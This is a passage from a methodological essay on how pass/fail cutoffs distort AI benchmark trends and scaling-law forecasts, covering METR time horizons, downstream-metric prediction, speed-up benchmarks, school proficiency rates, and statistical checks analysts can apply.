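METR's horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The critics suggest that some of this acceleration comes from combining two suites of tasks. SWAA tasks mainly determine horizons of a few seconds, and the longer HCAST tasks mainly determine horizons of several minutes or more. If HCAST separates strong from weak models more sharply, steady progress will look faster once models' horizons depend mainly on HCAST.

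An example with invented slopes shows how large this effect could be. Suppose ability is measured by a model's true horizon, the task length it can manage half the time, and that this horizon doubles at a steady rate. Suppose also that each doubling of task length divides the odds of passing by 1.5 on SWAA and by 2.7 on HCAST. At a horizon of 6 seconds, the model's score rises at a rate of about 3.2 points per doubling of the horizon. At 4 minutes, it rises at about 6.8 points per doubling, more than twice the earlier rate, although ability grows steadily throughout. The gradual slope on SWAA spreads its gains over a wide range of ability, so fewer of them come while the model's horizon is within the range of SWAA task lengths.

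Some evidence suggests that the suites differ. Kwa and colleagues found a steeper trend when they used only HCAST. Strong models also fail short tasks more often than a single curve predicts, as they would if success changed more gradually on SWAA.

The critics' theoretical reason is weaker. They argue that HCAST must separate models more sharply because each of its tasks combines many small actions. But in the earlier chain model, extra steps can move a rise to larger scales without making it steeper.

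METR's sensitivity study offers the best evidence against the seam as an explanation. The study began with GPT-4, and removing SWAA changed the horizons by less than 10%. GPT-4's horizon was more than two minutes even after METR revised it downwards, which is well beyond the seam. The seam therefore cannot explain much of why growth has been faster since 2024 than since 2023.

It could still explain part of the contrast with 2019 to 2022. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do little beyond the SWAA tasks, so nobody can check their horizons by removing those tasks. METR (2026) also notes that its long-run trend became slightly less straight with the newer suite.

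Evidence from outside METR's suite is mixed. On Project Euler, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every 75 days between March 2025 and March 2026. These problems all come from one source, so rapid recent growth can occur without combining tasks from different sources. But the data start too late to show whether growth sped up in 2024, and the estimate uses only seven models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, also accelerated in 2024. The critics reply that it may have the same problem, because benchmarks released since then separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and because it is a single benchmark, this change in the mix of benchmarks doesn't affect it.

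Whether growth is still accelerating is a separate question. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the newer METR data. An ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 4.3 months fitted about as well as curves that accelerate or level off, but the forecasts differ greatly. The exponential reaches a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, while one of the accelerating curves reaches it at the end of 2029.

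### Level, growth and acceleration under a different conversion

Changing the human times shows which claims depend on them. The table shows the effects of three changes to the human times for all of METR's tasks, assuming the passes and fails stay the same.

| Change to the human times | Horizons | Doubling time | Acceleration |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Every time doubles | Double | Unchanged | Unchanged |
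| Every tenfold range becomes twelvefold | Change by different amounts | 7% shorter throughout | Unchanged |
| Only ranges above one hour become twelvefold | Change above one hour | 7% shorter above one hour | Growth appears to speed up by 8% at one hour |

The level of a horizon depends entirely on the conversion. Timing faster people, choosing another curve or moving to another domain can change it by a factor of two or far more. A claim like "this model can do 12-hour tasks" holds only for METR's tasks and human testers, at a 50% success rate.

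Stretching every range equally changes the doubling time but leaves the growth exponential. Only a change of scale as drastic as taking logarithms would turn the exponential into a straight line. Even that would not change forecasts in hours, because converting the straight line back gives the same dates.

The acceleration could come from overestimating how long the hardest tasks take people, but the errors would have to be very large. Growth since 2024 has been 2.2 times as fast as over the whole period since 2019. To cancel that difference, the 7.2 recorded doublings between horizons of 5 minutes and 12 hours would have to be only 3.3 real ones. A task recorded as 12 hours would then take a person about 48 minutes, one fifteenth as long. METR's researchers usually estimate a task's length to within a factor of four, and the errors would all have to be in the same direction. Timing errors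 could therefore account for some of the acceleration but probably not most of it. A difference in how sharply the task suites separate models is still possible for the years before GPT-4, from which METR has few models and almost no results on long tasks.

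## Do benchmark scaling laws survive a change of metric or cutoff?

METR's trend describes finished models. Developers also want to know how a large model will score before they pay to train it, so they usually train a series of small models and extrapolate. These forecasts are a practical test of scoring rules because they show which scores follow the same curve in small and large models.

### Predicting loss first and pass rate second

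Most forecasts take two steps. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which compares ways of cleaning web text for training, first fits a power law with a floor to the losses of small models, typically those with up to a billion parameters:

loss = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is training compute and E is the floor. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that converts loss into accuracy. To forecast a larger model, it calculates the expected loss and reads the accuracy off the second curve. The detour through loss makes sense because accuracy is noisy and moves in steps, whereas loss changes continuously.

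The second step can magnify an error in the first. Suppose the S-shaped curve has a steepness of 10 per unit of loss. If the predicted loss is off by 0.03, a predicted accuracy of 50% is off by about 7 percentage points, but a predicted accuracy of 2% is off by less than one point. The forecast is most sensitive to errors in the predicted loss in the middle of the curve, where accuracy changes fastest.

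Fitting a separate S-shaped curve to each task can predict benchmark scores well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) does this for 17 tasks, then averages the results and rescales them to estimate the score on a larger suite. For one model, the predicted score was 0.3837 and the measured score 0.3865.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows that putting the predicted average single-attempt pass rate into the formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, gives too high a result. Suppose a model passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average pass rate is 50%, which would imply a pass@10 of 99.9%. The true average pass@10 is 83%, because the model fails all ten attempts at the harder task 35% of the time.

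### Skipping the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested whether the detour through loss is necessary. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. The formula is the same as the one for a chain of steps that must all succeed, but they do not claim that this mechanism explains their results.

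They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for a two-step method with an S-shaped curve and 6.7% for one with a straight line. They attribute the difference to errors that build up over the two steps. The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the paper also reports an average error of 4.7% for the direct formula across twelve benchmarks. The error ranged from 0.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4% on LBPP, a set of programming problems.

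A pass rate can therefore be predictable without a continuous score in between. But Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, so their fits begin after performance has already risen above chance. They found extrapolation reliable only above a compute threshold that differed between tasks. Many curves also look straight over a range as short as a factor of 6.7.

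On HumanEval, the scaling exponent depended on k, the number of attempts allowed. Krajewski and colleagues found that −ln(pass@k) fell faster with k for models trained with more compute, and their formula captures this with a term that multiplies the logarithms of compute and k. Because of this term, −ln(pass@k) also falls faster with compute when k is larger, so a scaling exponent for pass@1 does not apply to pass@32, even with the same models and unit tests.

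### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed up the "mirage" paper with *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. They looked for the point between loss and accuracy at which predictability is lost, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They traced each question through the calculations that turn a model's output into a score.

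The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of all the text it could have written. Taking the exponential gives the probability itself, and dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct option's share. The model's answer counts as right if the correct option has the largest share.

At each stage, they measured how strongly a question's score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-probability. Once the probability was divided by the total for the listed options, only about 40% did. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. This order of metrics, from most to least correlated with compute,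 held in at least 82% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of correlation.

This is because the last stages also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and each of three wrong options 0.5%. The correct option's share of the total is 40%, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 2%, one wrong option 3% and the other two 0.5% each. The correct option is now twice as likely, but its share has fallen to 33% and the model gets the question wrong.

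The cutoff set by the most likely wrong answer therefore moves as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. They argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out in an average, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the mark, depending on how close each option was to being the most likely answer.

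On ARC Challenge, the largest measured loss of correlation occurred between two continuous scores, before any pass mark was applied. The share of questions showing the correlation fell from 90% to 40%. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score or the correct option's share therefore removes the final cutoff but recovers only part of the predictability.

The further drop at the last stage is partly arithmetic. If every model below a certain size gets a question wrong and every model above it gets it right, the results are as orderly as pass/fail results can be. But with many models, their rank correlation with compute is 0.87 if the switch comes halfway through the series, and below 0.75 if it comes in the first or last quarter. Some questions with low correlations for accuracy therefore had perfectly regular results.

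### How many tasks scale predictably?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' error rates to their loss. They called a task predictable if performance was linear in loss after a simple transformation. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified.

*Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* (Robertson, 2025) lists how they classified the other 28 tasks. Nine had no trend, seven were noisy, six changed direction, four got worse as loss improved, and two improved suddenly. A fixed cutoff could explain the two sudden improvements. It can't explain a decline if the underlying scores all improve, because better scores can only move more attempts past it. A moving cutoff, such as the probability of the most likely wrong answer, could produce a decline.

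Changing the text used to measure loss, which is plotted on the horizontal axis, also changed the results, even though the models and their test scores stayed the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text reversed which group appeared to be ahead.

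The same task can show different trends in two studies. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and show three with clearly different trends. The trend on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The first group offered fewer answer options, which changes the cutoff on every question, though the two studies also differed in model architecture and question format. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one group's models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal the trend visible in the other group's results.

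Robertson objects that Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by eye, without a numerical criterion. He gave images of the same 46 plots to OpenAI's o3 model with several sets of instructions. The model classified 3 tasks as predictable under the strictest instructions, and 23, 24 and 30 under the others. The counts of 24 and 30 came from two runs with identical instructions.

An AI model assigned these labels by reading images, so they do not show how much human experts would disagree. The strictest run looks unreliable, since Lourie and colleagues had called two of its three "predictable" tasks noisy. But the objection still has merit, because "predictable" is itself a pass/fail verdict on how well a curve fits, and the share of tasks that pass depends on the cutoff. The least disputed result is that 16 of the 46 tasks were not predictable. o3 agreed with Lourie and colleagues about these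 tasks in all four runs, and they include every task with no trend and every task on which performance got worse.

Robertson suggests a numerical rule, such as requiring the fitted curve to explain at least 90% of the variance. That would make the count reproducible, but what it means would still be unclear. A task on which every model scores at chance would fail the rule because it has almost no variance to explain, even though its next result is easy to guess.

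### Continuous proxies

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaces pass rates in small models with the number of bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answer, which is a form of log-probability. This measure remains informative on GSM8K and HumanEval, where small models rarely pass. When it was plotted against loss, the results fell on a single curve for models of different sizes and with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. So did average accuracy on five easier benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Lourie and colleagues, who looked at tasks one at a time, because an average over several benchmarks can be smooth even when some of the benchmarks are not.

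DataDecide (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) is a testbed for a more limited prediction, which of two training datasets will produce the better model. It contains models trained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that scores based on the probability small models assigned to the right answer predicted the ranking of models with a billion parameters, using 0.01% of the larger models' compute.

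Patel and colleagues developed 80 further proxies, which measure how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution written by an expert or a stronger AI. The model doesn't have to solve the problem, so even one that would fail every question can show some progress. On DataDecide's 25 datasets, their best proxy ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly at about 0.001% of the target compute, where guessing would get about half right. Small models' benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well.

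That proxy scores each token with a cutoff rather than on a continuous scale. A token passes if it is among the model's five most likely, and common tokens get more weight. A test of 100 questions produces 100 pass/fail results when only the final answer is scored, but up to 100,000 when each of the last 1,000 tokens of every solution is scored. These results are not independent, but with so many of them, a small improvement in the model is much more likely to change some from fail to pass. This suggests that a proxy with cutoffs can work if it has enough of them and they are easy enough for weak models to pass sometimes. However, Patel and colleagues chose this proxy as the best of 80 after seeing the results, which probably makes it look better than it is.

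Ranking models correctly is weaker evidence than forecasting their scores accurately, because a cutoff can change the shape of a scaling curve without changing the models' order. So the success of proxies on DataDecide doesn't show whether the scaling curves are free of cutoff effects.

Patel and colleagues also used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, to forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The root-mean-square error averaged 2.4 percentage points for forecasts from their proxies, 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On HellaSwag, all three methods explained more than 90% of the variance in the early data, but the forecast from loss missed the final score by 9.4 points, while the forecast from the proxy missed it by 0.3.

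The proxies gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, and loss or compute did better on the other five. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the proxy's forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. All of these forecasts are for a single training run, and Patel and colleagues did not test their proxies on agents.

### The order in which abilities appear

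The crossing-scale formula showed that moving a cutoff can reverse the order in which two tasks pass. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured that order by testing language models on 91 short tasks at regular intervals during training. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

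They recorded when each model first reached a given accuracy on each task, then compared the order of tasks between models. The average rank correlation was 0.86 when the required accuracy was 50%, and 0.79 when a model had to stay above 80% for three tests in a row. The correlation fell to 0.53 when they instead required half of the model's own best accuracy on the task, and to 0.50 when they required 80% of it.

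Liu and colleagues think the relative measures are misleading because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being good at the task. A model that peaks at 10% accuracy would count as having acquired the ability at 5%. The objection is reasonable, but their treatment of failures may have inflated the higher correlations. They placed all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its list. Suppose two models fail the same 40 tasks out of 100 and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.77, because both lists end with the same 40 tasks.

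Wang's September 2026 reanalysis used four of these training runs and avoided the problem by excluding ties and tasks that a model never learned. Wang used the area under the learning curve, the time of its steepest step, and five required accuracies from 30% to 70%. The middle columns of the table show how often two models agreed on which of two tasks came first, with the number of task pairs in brackets. The last column compares each combined task's own components with unrelated simple tasks.

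| Measure of when a task is learned | A combined task and its component | Two unrelated simple tasks | Advantage of true components |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% accuracy | 94% (17) | 69% (27) | +8.6 points |
| 40% accuracy | 82% (11) | 58% (24) | +3.4 points |
| 50% accuracy | 83% (12) | 75% (19) | +5.2 points |
| 60% accuracy | 91% (11) | 87% (20) | +1.8 points |
| 70% accuracy | 92% (12) | 84% (21) | +1.5 points |
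| Steepest step | 87% (31) | 59% (27) | −6.8 points |
| Area under the curve | 91% (46) | 78% (36) | +2.9 points |

Models agreed on the order more often than the 50% expected by chance, whichever measure Wang used. The explanation that models learn components and then combine them is much less certain. At each of the five accuracy levels, the advantage of true components is small and its uncertainty range includes zero. The results on the other two measures were also inconclusive. The samples are small too, with 11 to 17 pairs of a combined task and its component.

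Whether the component task or the combined task comes first also depends on the measure. Where one clearly preceded the other, the component came first in only 25 to 28% of cases at the five accuracy levels and 25% by the steepest step, but in 62% by the area under the curve.

Wang traces many of the reversals to answer formats. At one point in training, a model scored 81% on giving the first letter of a text as a capital but only 7% on just giving the first letter. The simpler task accepted a narrower range of answers, and this stricter cutoff directly affected the order of the two abilities.

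The five accuracy levels are success levels, not cutoffs, because exact match had already marked each answer right or wrong. Testing whether the order holds under a more lenient cutoff would require re-scoring the original answers.

### Speed-up and medal cutoffs

The cutoff is easier to vary in benchmarks that measure how much a model speeds up a program, because each attempt already has a numerical score. In KernelBench, for example, models write programs for graphics processors, and a program passes if it is correct and beats a standard version's speed by more than a chosen factor. In the *Accelerate Bench* and *GSO* results described earlier, pass rates fell as the required speed-up rose.

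A lower pass rate at a stricter cutoff is unavoidable. The ranking of agents changes only if one agent's results are more spread out than another's, or if they do well on different tasks. The table gives an invented example with the four cutoffs that *Accelerate Bench* uses. Agent A has a typical speed-up of 3 and gives consistent results. Its successor is exactly twice as fast on every attempt. Agent B has a typical speed-up of only 2, but its results vary widely. (The logarithms of the speed-ups follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.3 for A and its successor and 1 for B.)

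| Required speed-up | Agent A | Successor to A | Agent B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.25 | 99.8% | 100% | 68% |
| 2 | 91% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 4% | 73% | 18% |
| 10 | 0% | 4% | 5% |

Agent A leads agent B by 41 percentage points at a cutoff of 2 but trails it by 14 at a cutoff of 5. At a cutoff of 10, B slightly leads even A's successor. The successor is twice as fast as A, but whether an analyst would report stagnation or a breakthrough depends on the cutoff. The doubling of speed adds less than one point at a cutoff of 1.25, 9 points at 2, 69 points at 5 and 4 points at 10.

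MLE-bench gives agents past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and awards medals by comparing their scores with those of the human entrants. The cutoff is therefore a leaderboard position, and the score needed to reach it varies between competitions. Suppose half of the entrants in one competition scored above 0.905 and a gold medal required 0.914. An agent that improved from 0.904 to 0.915 would move from the bottom half to gold. In a competition where a bronze medal required 0.95, the same improvement would earn no medal. So even if an agent improves at a steady rate, the share of competitions in which it wins a medal can rise quickly or slowly depending on how the human scores were spread.

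## How can an analyst tell whether a curve is a product of its cutoff?

An analyst needs several checks, because a cutoff can distort one feature of a curve and leave another unchanged. The analyst needs the underlying score of every attempt to vary the cutoff, attempt a data collapse or plot the scores, and needs the tasks and their cutoffs to simulate smooth progress. The published pass rates are enough to test how well a power law fits them.

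### 1. Vary the cutoff

The analyst can re-score every attempt at several cutoffs, plot the pass rate against scale for each, and compare the slopes and the positions of any jumps. If the underlying score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in scale, raising the cutoff by 10 points moves the jump to a scale ten times larger. But if the underlying score jumps from 20 to 60 at one scale, the pass rate jumps at that same scale for every cutoff between 20 and 60.

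Benchmarks for writing fast computer programs, such as *KernelBench* (2025), make it easy to check whether a curve is a product of its cutoff, because the required speed-up is adjustable. *HPC-Bench* (2026) plots pass rates against the required speed-up. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents with and without expert guidance at speed-up cutoffs of 1, 1.5 and 2. Guidance raised the overall pass rate at all three, so the choice among them does not change the direction of its effect.

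In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs above every possible score, with a confidence band. They studied programs that learn by trial and error, mainly on Atari video games, with scores scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. The curves for two algorithms often cross. For example, an algorithm called IQN appeared to beat one called Rainbow at cutoffs of 2 and above, but to lose to it at lower cutoffs.

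If the slope changes when the analyst varies the cutoff, the fitted exponent is partly a product of the scoring. A constant slope does little to rule out an artefact, because the slope also stays the same in the exponential-noise and birth-death examples.

The scoring rule may also contain a second cutoff that the analyst has not varied. *HPC-Bench* gives incorrect programs a speed-up of zero, so lowering the required speed-up can't show how close they came to being correct. *FastKernels* (2026) compares a program's effect on a complete AI model with that of a reference version, and fixes the required correctness in advance for each item or family of items. To test the whole scoring rule, the analyst would have to vary the correctness requirement too.

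### The same problem in school tests

Educational researchers have studied pass rates for longer than AI researchers have. Under No Child Left Behind, a US education law, states chose the test score that made a pupil "proficient", and schools with too few proficient pupils faced sanctions. *The problem with “proficiency”* (Ho, 2008) showed that trends in the share of proficient pupils, and gaps in that share between groups, depend on the cutoff.

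Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores, each with a standard deviation of 100 points. Group A averages 550 and group B averages 450. A year later, both averages have risen by 20 points, so the gap is still 100 points.

| Cutoff | Group A passing | Group B passing | Gap in percentage points |
|---:|:---|:---|:---|
| 400 | 93.3% → 95.5% | 69.1% → 75.8% | 24.2 → 19.7 |
| 500 | 69.1% → 75.8% | 30.9% → 38.2% | 38.3 → 37.6 |
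| 600 | 30.9% → 38.2% | 6.7% → 9.7% | 24.2 → 28.5 |

The gap seems to be closing at the lowest cutoff and widening at the highest. Two AI developers whose models improve equally fast could likewise appear to converge on an easy benchmark and diverge on a hard one.

Real distributions can also change shape. *Why We Shouldn’t Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement* (Eduwonkette, 2008) reported that the average score on New York State's English test was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, while the share of proficient pupils rose from 68% to 71%. If the scores had kept the same bell-shaped spread, that rise would have meant an average gain of about 0.09 standard deviations.

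Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, discuss a partial remedy. It uses the inverse of the bell curve to convert each pass rate into the number of standard deviations between the group's average and the cutoff. In the example, the converted gap is exactly one standard deviation at every cutoff, before and after the gain. The conversion assumes that both groups have bell curves of equal width on some common scale. Real scores do not always meet that assumption. On a national US test, trends in the converted gaps still differed greatly between two official cutoffs.

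### 2. Attempt a data collapse

Font-Clos and colleagues used a data collapse to show what the cutoff did to their durations. The same idea works for pass rates, including those whose slope does not change with the cutoff. In the earlier example, the score averages a·ln(s) plus exponential noise with mean b, and the cutoff is τ. The pass rate can be rewritten as

e^(−τ/b)·s^(a/b) = (s·e^(−τ/a))^(a/b).

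The scale and the cutoff now appear only in the product s·e^(−τ/a). If the analyst plots pass rates against this product instead of against s, the curves for all cutoffs fall on one line. With a = 1 and b = 2, the pass rate reaches 50% at a scale of 101 when τ is 6 and at 745 when τ is 8. Multiplying each scale by e^(−τ) gives 0.25 in both cases.

The analyst can estimate a from the shift between curves. Raising the cutoff by 2 points moves the curve to scales 7.4 times larger, so a = 2/ln(7.4), or about 1. The slope a/b is 0.5, so b is about 2. If the model is right, two cutoffs are enough to separate the rate of progress (a) from the amount of noise (b), which a single pass-rate curve can't do. Plotting the pass rate against s·e^(−τ/a) lines up the curves for different cutoffs whatever the shape of the noise, provided its distribution is the same at every scale.

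A transition caused by the models rather than the cutoff stays at the same scale when the cutoff changes. Suppose the pass rate is e^(−τ/2)·√(s/400) up to a scale of 400 and then stops rising, perhaps because larger models have no more useful data to learn from. The table compares the scale at which these curves level off with the scale at which the curves in the noise example reach 100%.

| Cutoff τ | Noise example: scale of the bend | After multiplying by e^(−τ) | Fixed transition: scale of the bend | After multiplying by e^(−τ) |
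|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 55 | 1 | 400 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 403 | 1 | 400 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1 | 400 | 0.13 |

Rescaling aligns the bends in the noise example and separates the bends at the fixed transition. Below the bends, all the curves have a slope of 0.5 and both sets collapse equally well, so an analyst whose largest model has a scale of 50 could not tell the two cases apart.

A failed collapse does not rule out a cutoff effect either. If larger models give more variable results, the curves for different cutoffs have different shapes and will not line up, even though the cutoff affects all of them. The method also needs cutoffs far enough apart to shift the curve noticeably. If neighbouring models differ tenfold in scale, sampling error could easily hide a twofold shift.

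### 3. Plot the scores and the single tasks

The most direct check is to plot the underlying score on the same horizontal axis as the pass rate. If the pass rate jumps while the score rises steadily, the cutoff produced the jump. Plotting each task separately then shows whether a smooth average hides sudden changes.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted the estimated difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks against the time humans take to complete it, and drew their fitted curve through the points. The points themselves show the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and how widely estimated difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. The plot cannot show near misses because the data contain only passes and fails.

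An average of continuous scores can lose as much information as a pass rate. *AscendGYM* (2026), another benchmark for fast programs, reports both the geometric mean speed-up and the pass rate. If one agent makes one program 16 times faster and leaves three others unchanged, and a second agent doubles the speed of all four, both have a geometric mean of 2. But at a cutoff of 1.5, the first agent passes 25% of the tasks and the second passes all of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games can dominate an ordinary mean. Some algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on *James Bond*.

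Another difficulty is that test designers can rarely show that a gain of 10 points means the same at the bottom of a scale as at the top. Stretching part of the scale can turn a smooth curve into a steep one. Ho and Reardon note that plausible changes of scale can change the gap between two groups' averages by more than 0.1 standard deviations. They prefer a measure based only on the order of scores, such as the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other.

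In the school example, that probability is 76% both before and after the gain. It involves no cutoff, and stretching the scale does not change it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a similar probability for comparing algorithms, but warn that it does not reflect the size of an improvement. An algorithm that is reliably 1% better on every task gets the same result as one that is twice as good.

### 4. Simulate smooth progress

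An analyst can estimate how large a jump steady progress could produce by simulating models whose scores rise smoothly on the benchmark's actual tasks, then applying its actual cutoffs. Each simulated model should make as many attempts as the real ones did. The analyst repeats the simulation thousands of times and compares the resulting curves with the published one on a feature chosen in advance, such as the largest rise between neighbouring models.

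Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, and the pass rate jumps from 15% to 75% between two of them. If the cutoffs for the 12 newly passed tasks lie within the same 10-point range, steady progress explains the jump. If the 20 cutoffs are evenly spread over 100 points, each model should pass only about two more tasks than the last, so the jump needs another explanation.

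Matching a curve with a model of smooth progress and a cutoff shows only that smooth progress could have produced it. An analyst who can freely choose the rate of progress and the amount of noise can reproduce almost any rising curve. The rate and the noise should therefore come from the raw scores, or at least from results other than the curve being tested.

Repeated runs on the same task must also agree as often in the simulation as they do in reality. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the AI-task pairs in METR's data, all of the AI's runs on the task had the same result. A curve of METR's type would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

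Similar results across runs of the same task can make a pass rate much more uncertain. OpenAI's o3 passed 40% of its RE-Bench runs, with eight runs on each of seven tasks. If all 56 runs were independent, the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points. If the eight runs on each task always agreed, there would be only seven independent results, and another set of seven similar tasks could easily give a rate 18 points higher or lower. A simulation that treats the runs as independent would make too many jumps look significant.

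### 5. Test the power law

Clauset and colleagues recommend first estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. They tried this on 10,000 random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and obtained 2.50. Fitting a straight line to a log-log histogram of the same numbers gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on how they chose the bins. The standard errors were only 0.05 and 0.02, too small to reveal the mistake.

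The likelihood has to be different for pass rates, because they are not a distribution of sizes. If a model at scale s passes k of n attempts and the formula predicts a pass rate of p(s), that model contributes

k·ln p(s) + (n − k)·ln(1 − p(s)),

and the best fit has the largest total over all models. This calculation can include a model that never passed. A straight line through the logarithms can't, because zero has no logarithm, and leaving out such models tends to make the fitted slope too shallow.

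The analyst next has to decide where the power law begins. Clauset and colleagues try different starting points and keep the one that brings the data and the fitted curve closest together. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the power-law region. Scaling curves include far fewer models. The GPT-3 arithmetic curves had four and the Pythia curves had seven, so an analyst who drops the smallest models to get a straighter line is almost certain to find one.

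After checking that a power law fits, the analyst compares it with other formulas. Clauset and colleagues use a likelihood ratio test, which can also show that the data are too weak to favour one formula over another. The table gives an invented example in which a power law and a logistic curve agree exactly at scales of 1 and 100.

| Scale | Power law | Logistic curve |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
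| 10 | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 200% | 75% |

The analyst would need about 20,000 attempts to distinguish the two formulas at a scale of 10, even if the pass rates at 1 and 100 were known exactly. At a scale of 1,000, 100 attempts would usually be enough. Predicting a larger model's results before seeing them is therefore a much stronger test than fitting the smaller models more precisely. The larger model should be well outside the range of the fit, because the two formulas also give similar predictions just above a scale of 100.

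A successful prediction doesn't establish how the underlying score changes with scale. The exponential-noise example would pass all of these tests at scales below its bend, although its score grows only logarithmically. When data are scarce, a power law with the wrong exponent can also fit well, as in the small birth-death sample. These tests can support a forecast of the pass rate at nearby scales, but determining how much of the slope comes from the scoring requires examining the underlying scores or changing the cutoff.

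### What evaluators would need to publish

Few of these checks are possible when an evaluator publishes only one pass rate per model. Outside analysts would need the raw score of every attempt, including the failures, with labels for the model, task and run. They would also need the cutoff for each task and the baseline used to calculate the scores. *KernelBench* measures speed-ups against PyTorch, a standard software library, while *D2K-Bench* measures them against the first correct program by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so a cutoff of 1.5 means something different on each.

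School testing shows how pass rates can displace other information. Ho and Reardon cite a 2007 report for which only 24 states could supply the averages and standard deviations needed to compare Black and white pupils in reading, and only 25 could do so in mathematics. Many of these states provided the data only after a formal request. According to Education Next's *Let's Leave the Worst Parts of NCLB Behind*, the law that replaced No Child Left Behind allows states to measure achievement in ways other than the share of proficient pupils.

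Publishing existing scores takes little effort, and an evaluator can do it without revealing the tasks, which might otherwise end up in training data. Additional runs take a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues, who released all their individual runs, estimated that five runs on more than 50 Atari games would take over 1,000 days of processor time. On a smaller set of 26 games, they found that reliable median scores would take 50 to 100 runs per game. Pooling runs across games gave good confidence intervals for the overall score with as few as ten runs per game.

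Some tasks, such as finding a hidden password, have no obvious continuous score. The evaluator can still publish every run, include easier versions of the task, and make enough attempts to measure low pass rates.

On other tasks, a continuous score exists but can be high for a wrong answer. A program that skips half of its calculations may run very fast, so benchmarks rightly require correctness before giving credit for speed. But averaging speed-ups over only the correct programs can make a better model score lower. Suppose an old model gets ten easy tasks right, each with a speed-up of 4, and fails ten hard ones. A new model matches it on the easy tasks and also gets the hard ones right, each with a speed-up of 1.5. The geometric mean over correct programs falls from 4 to 2.4, although the new model does at least as well on every task.

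*AscendGYM* avoids this by keeping the original program, with a speed-up of 1, wherever the agent finds no improvement. The mean then rises from 2 to 2.4. But a broken program gets the same score as a correct one that is no faster, so a reader also needs to know the share of correct programs.
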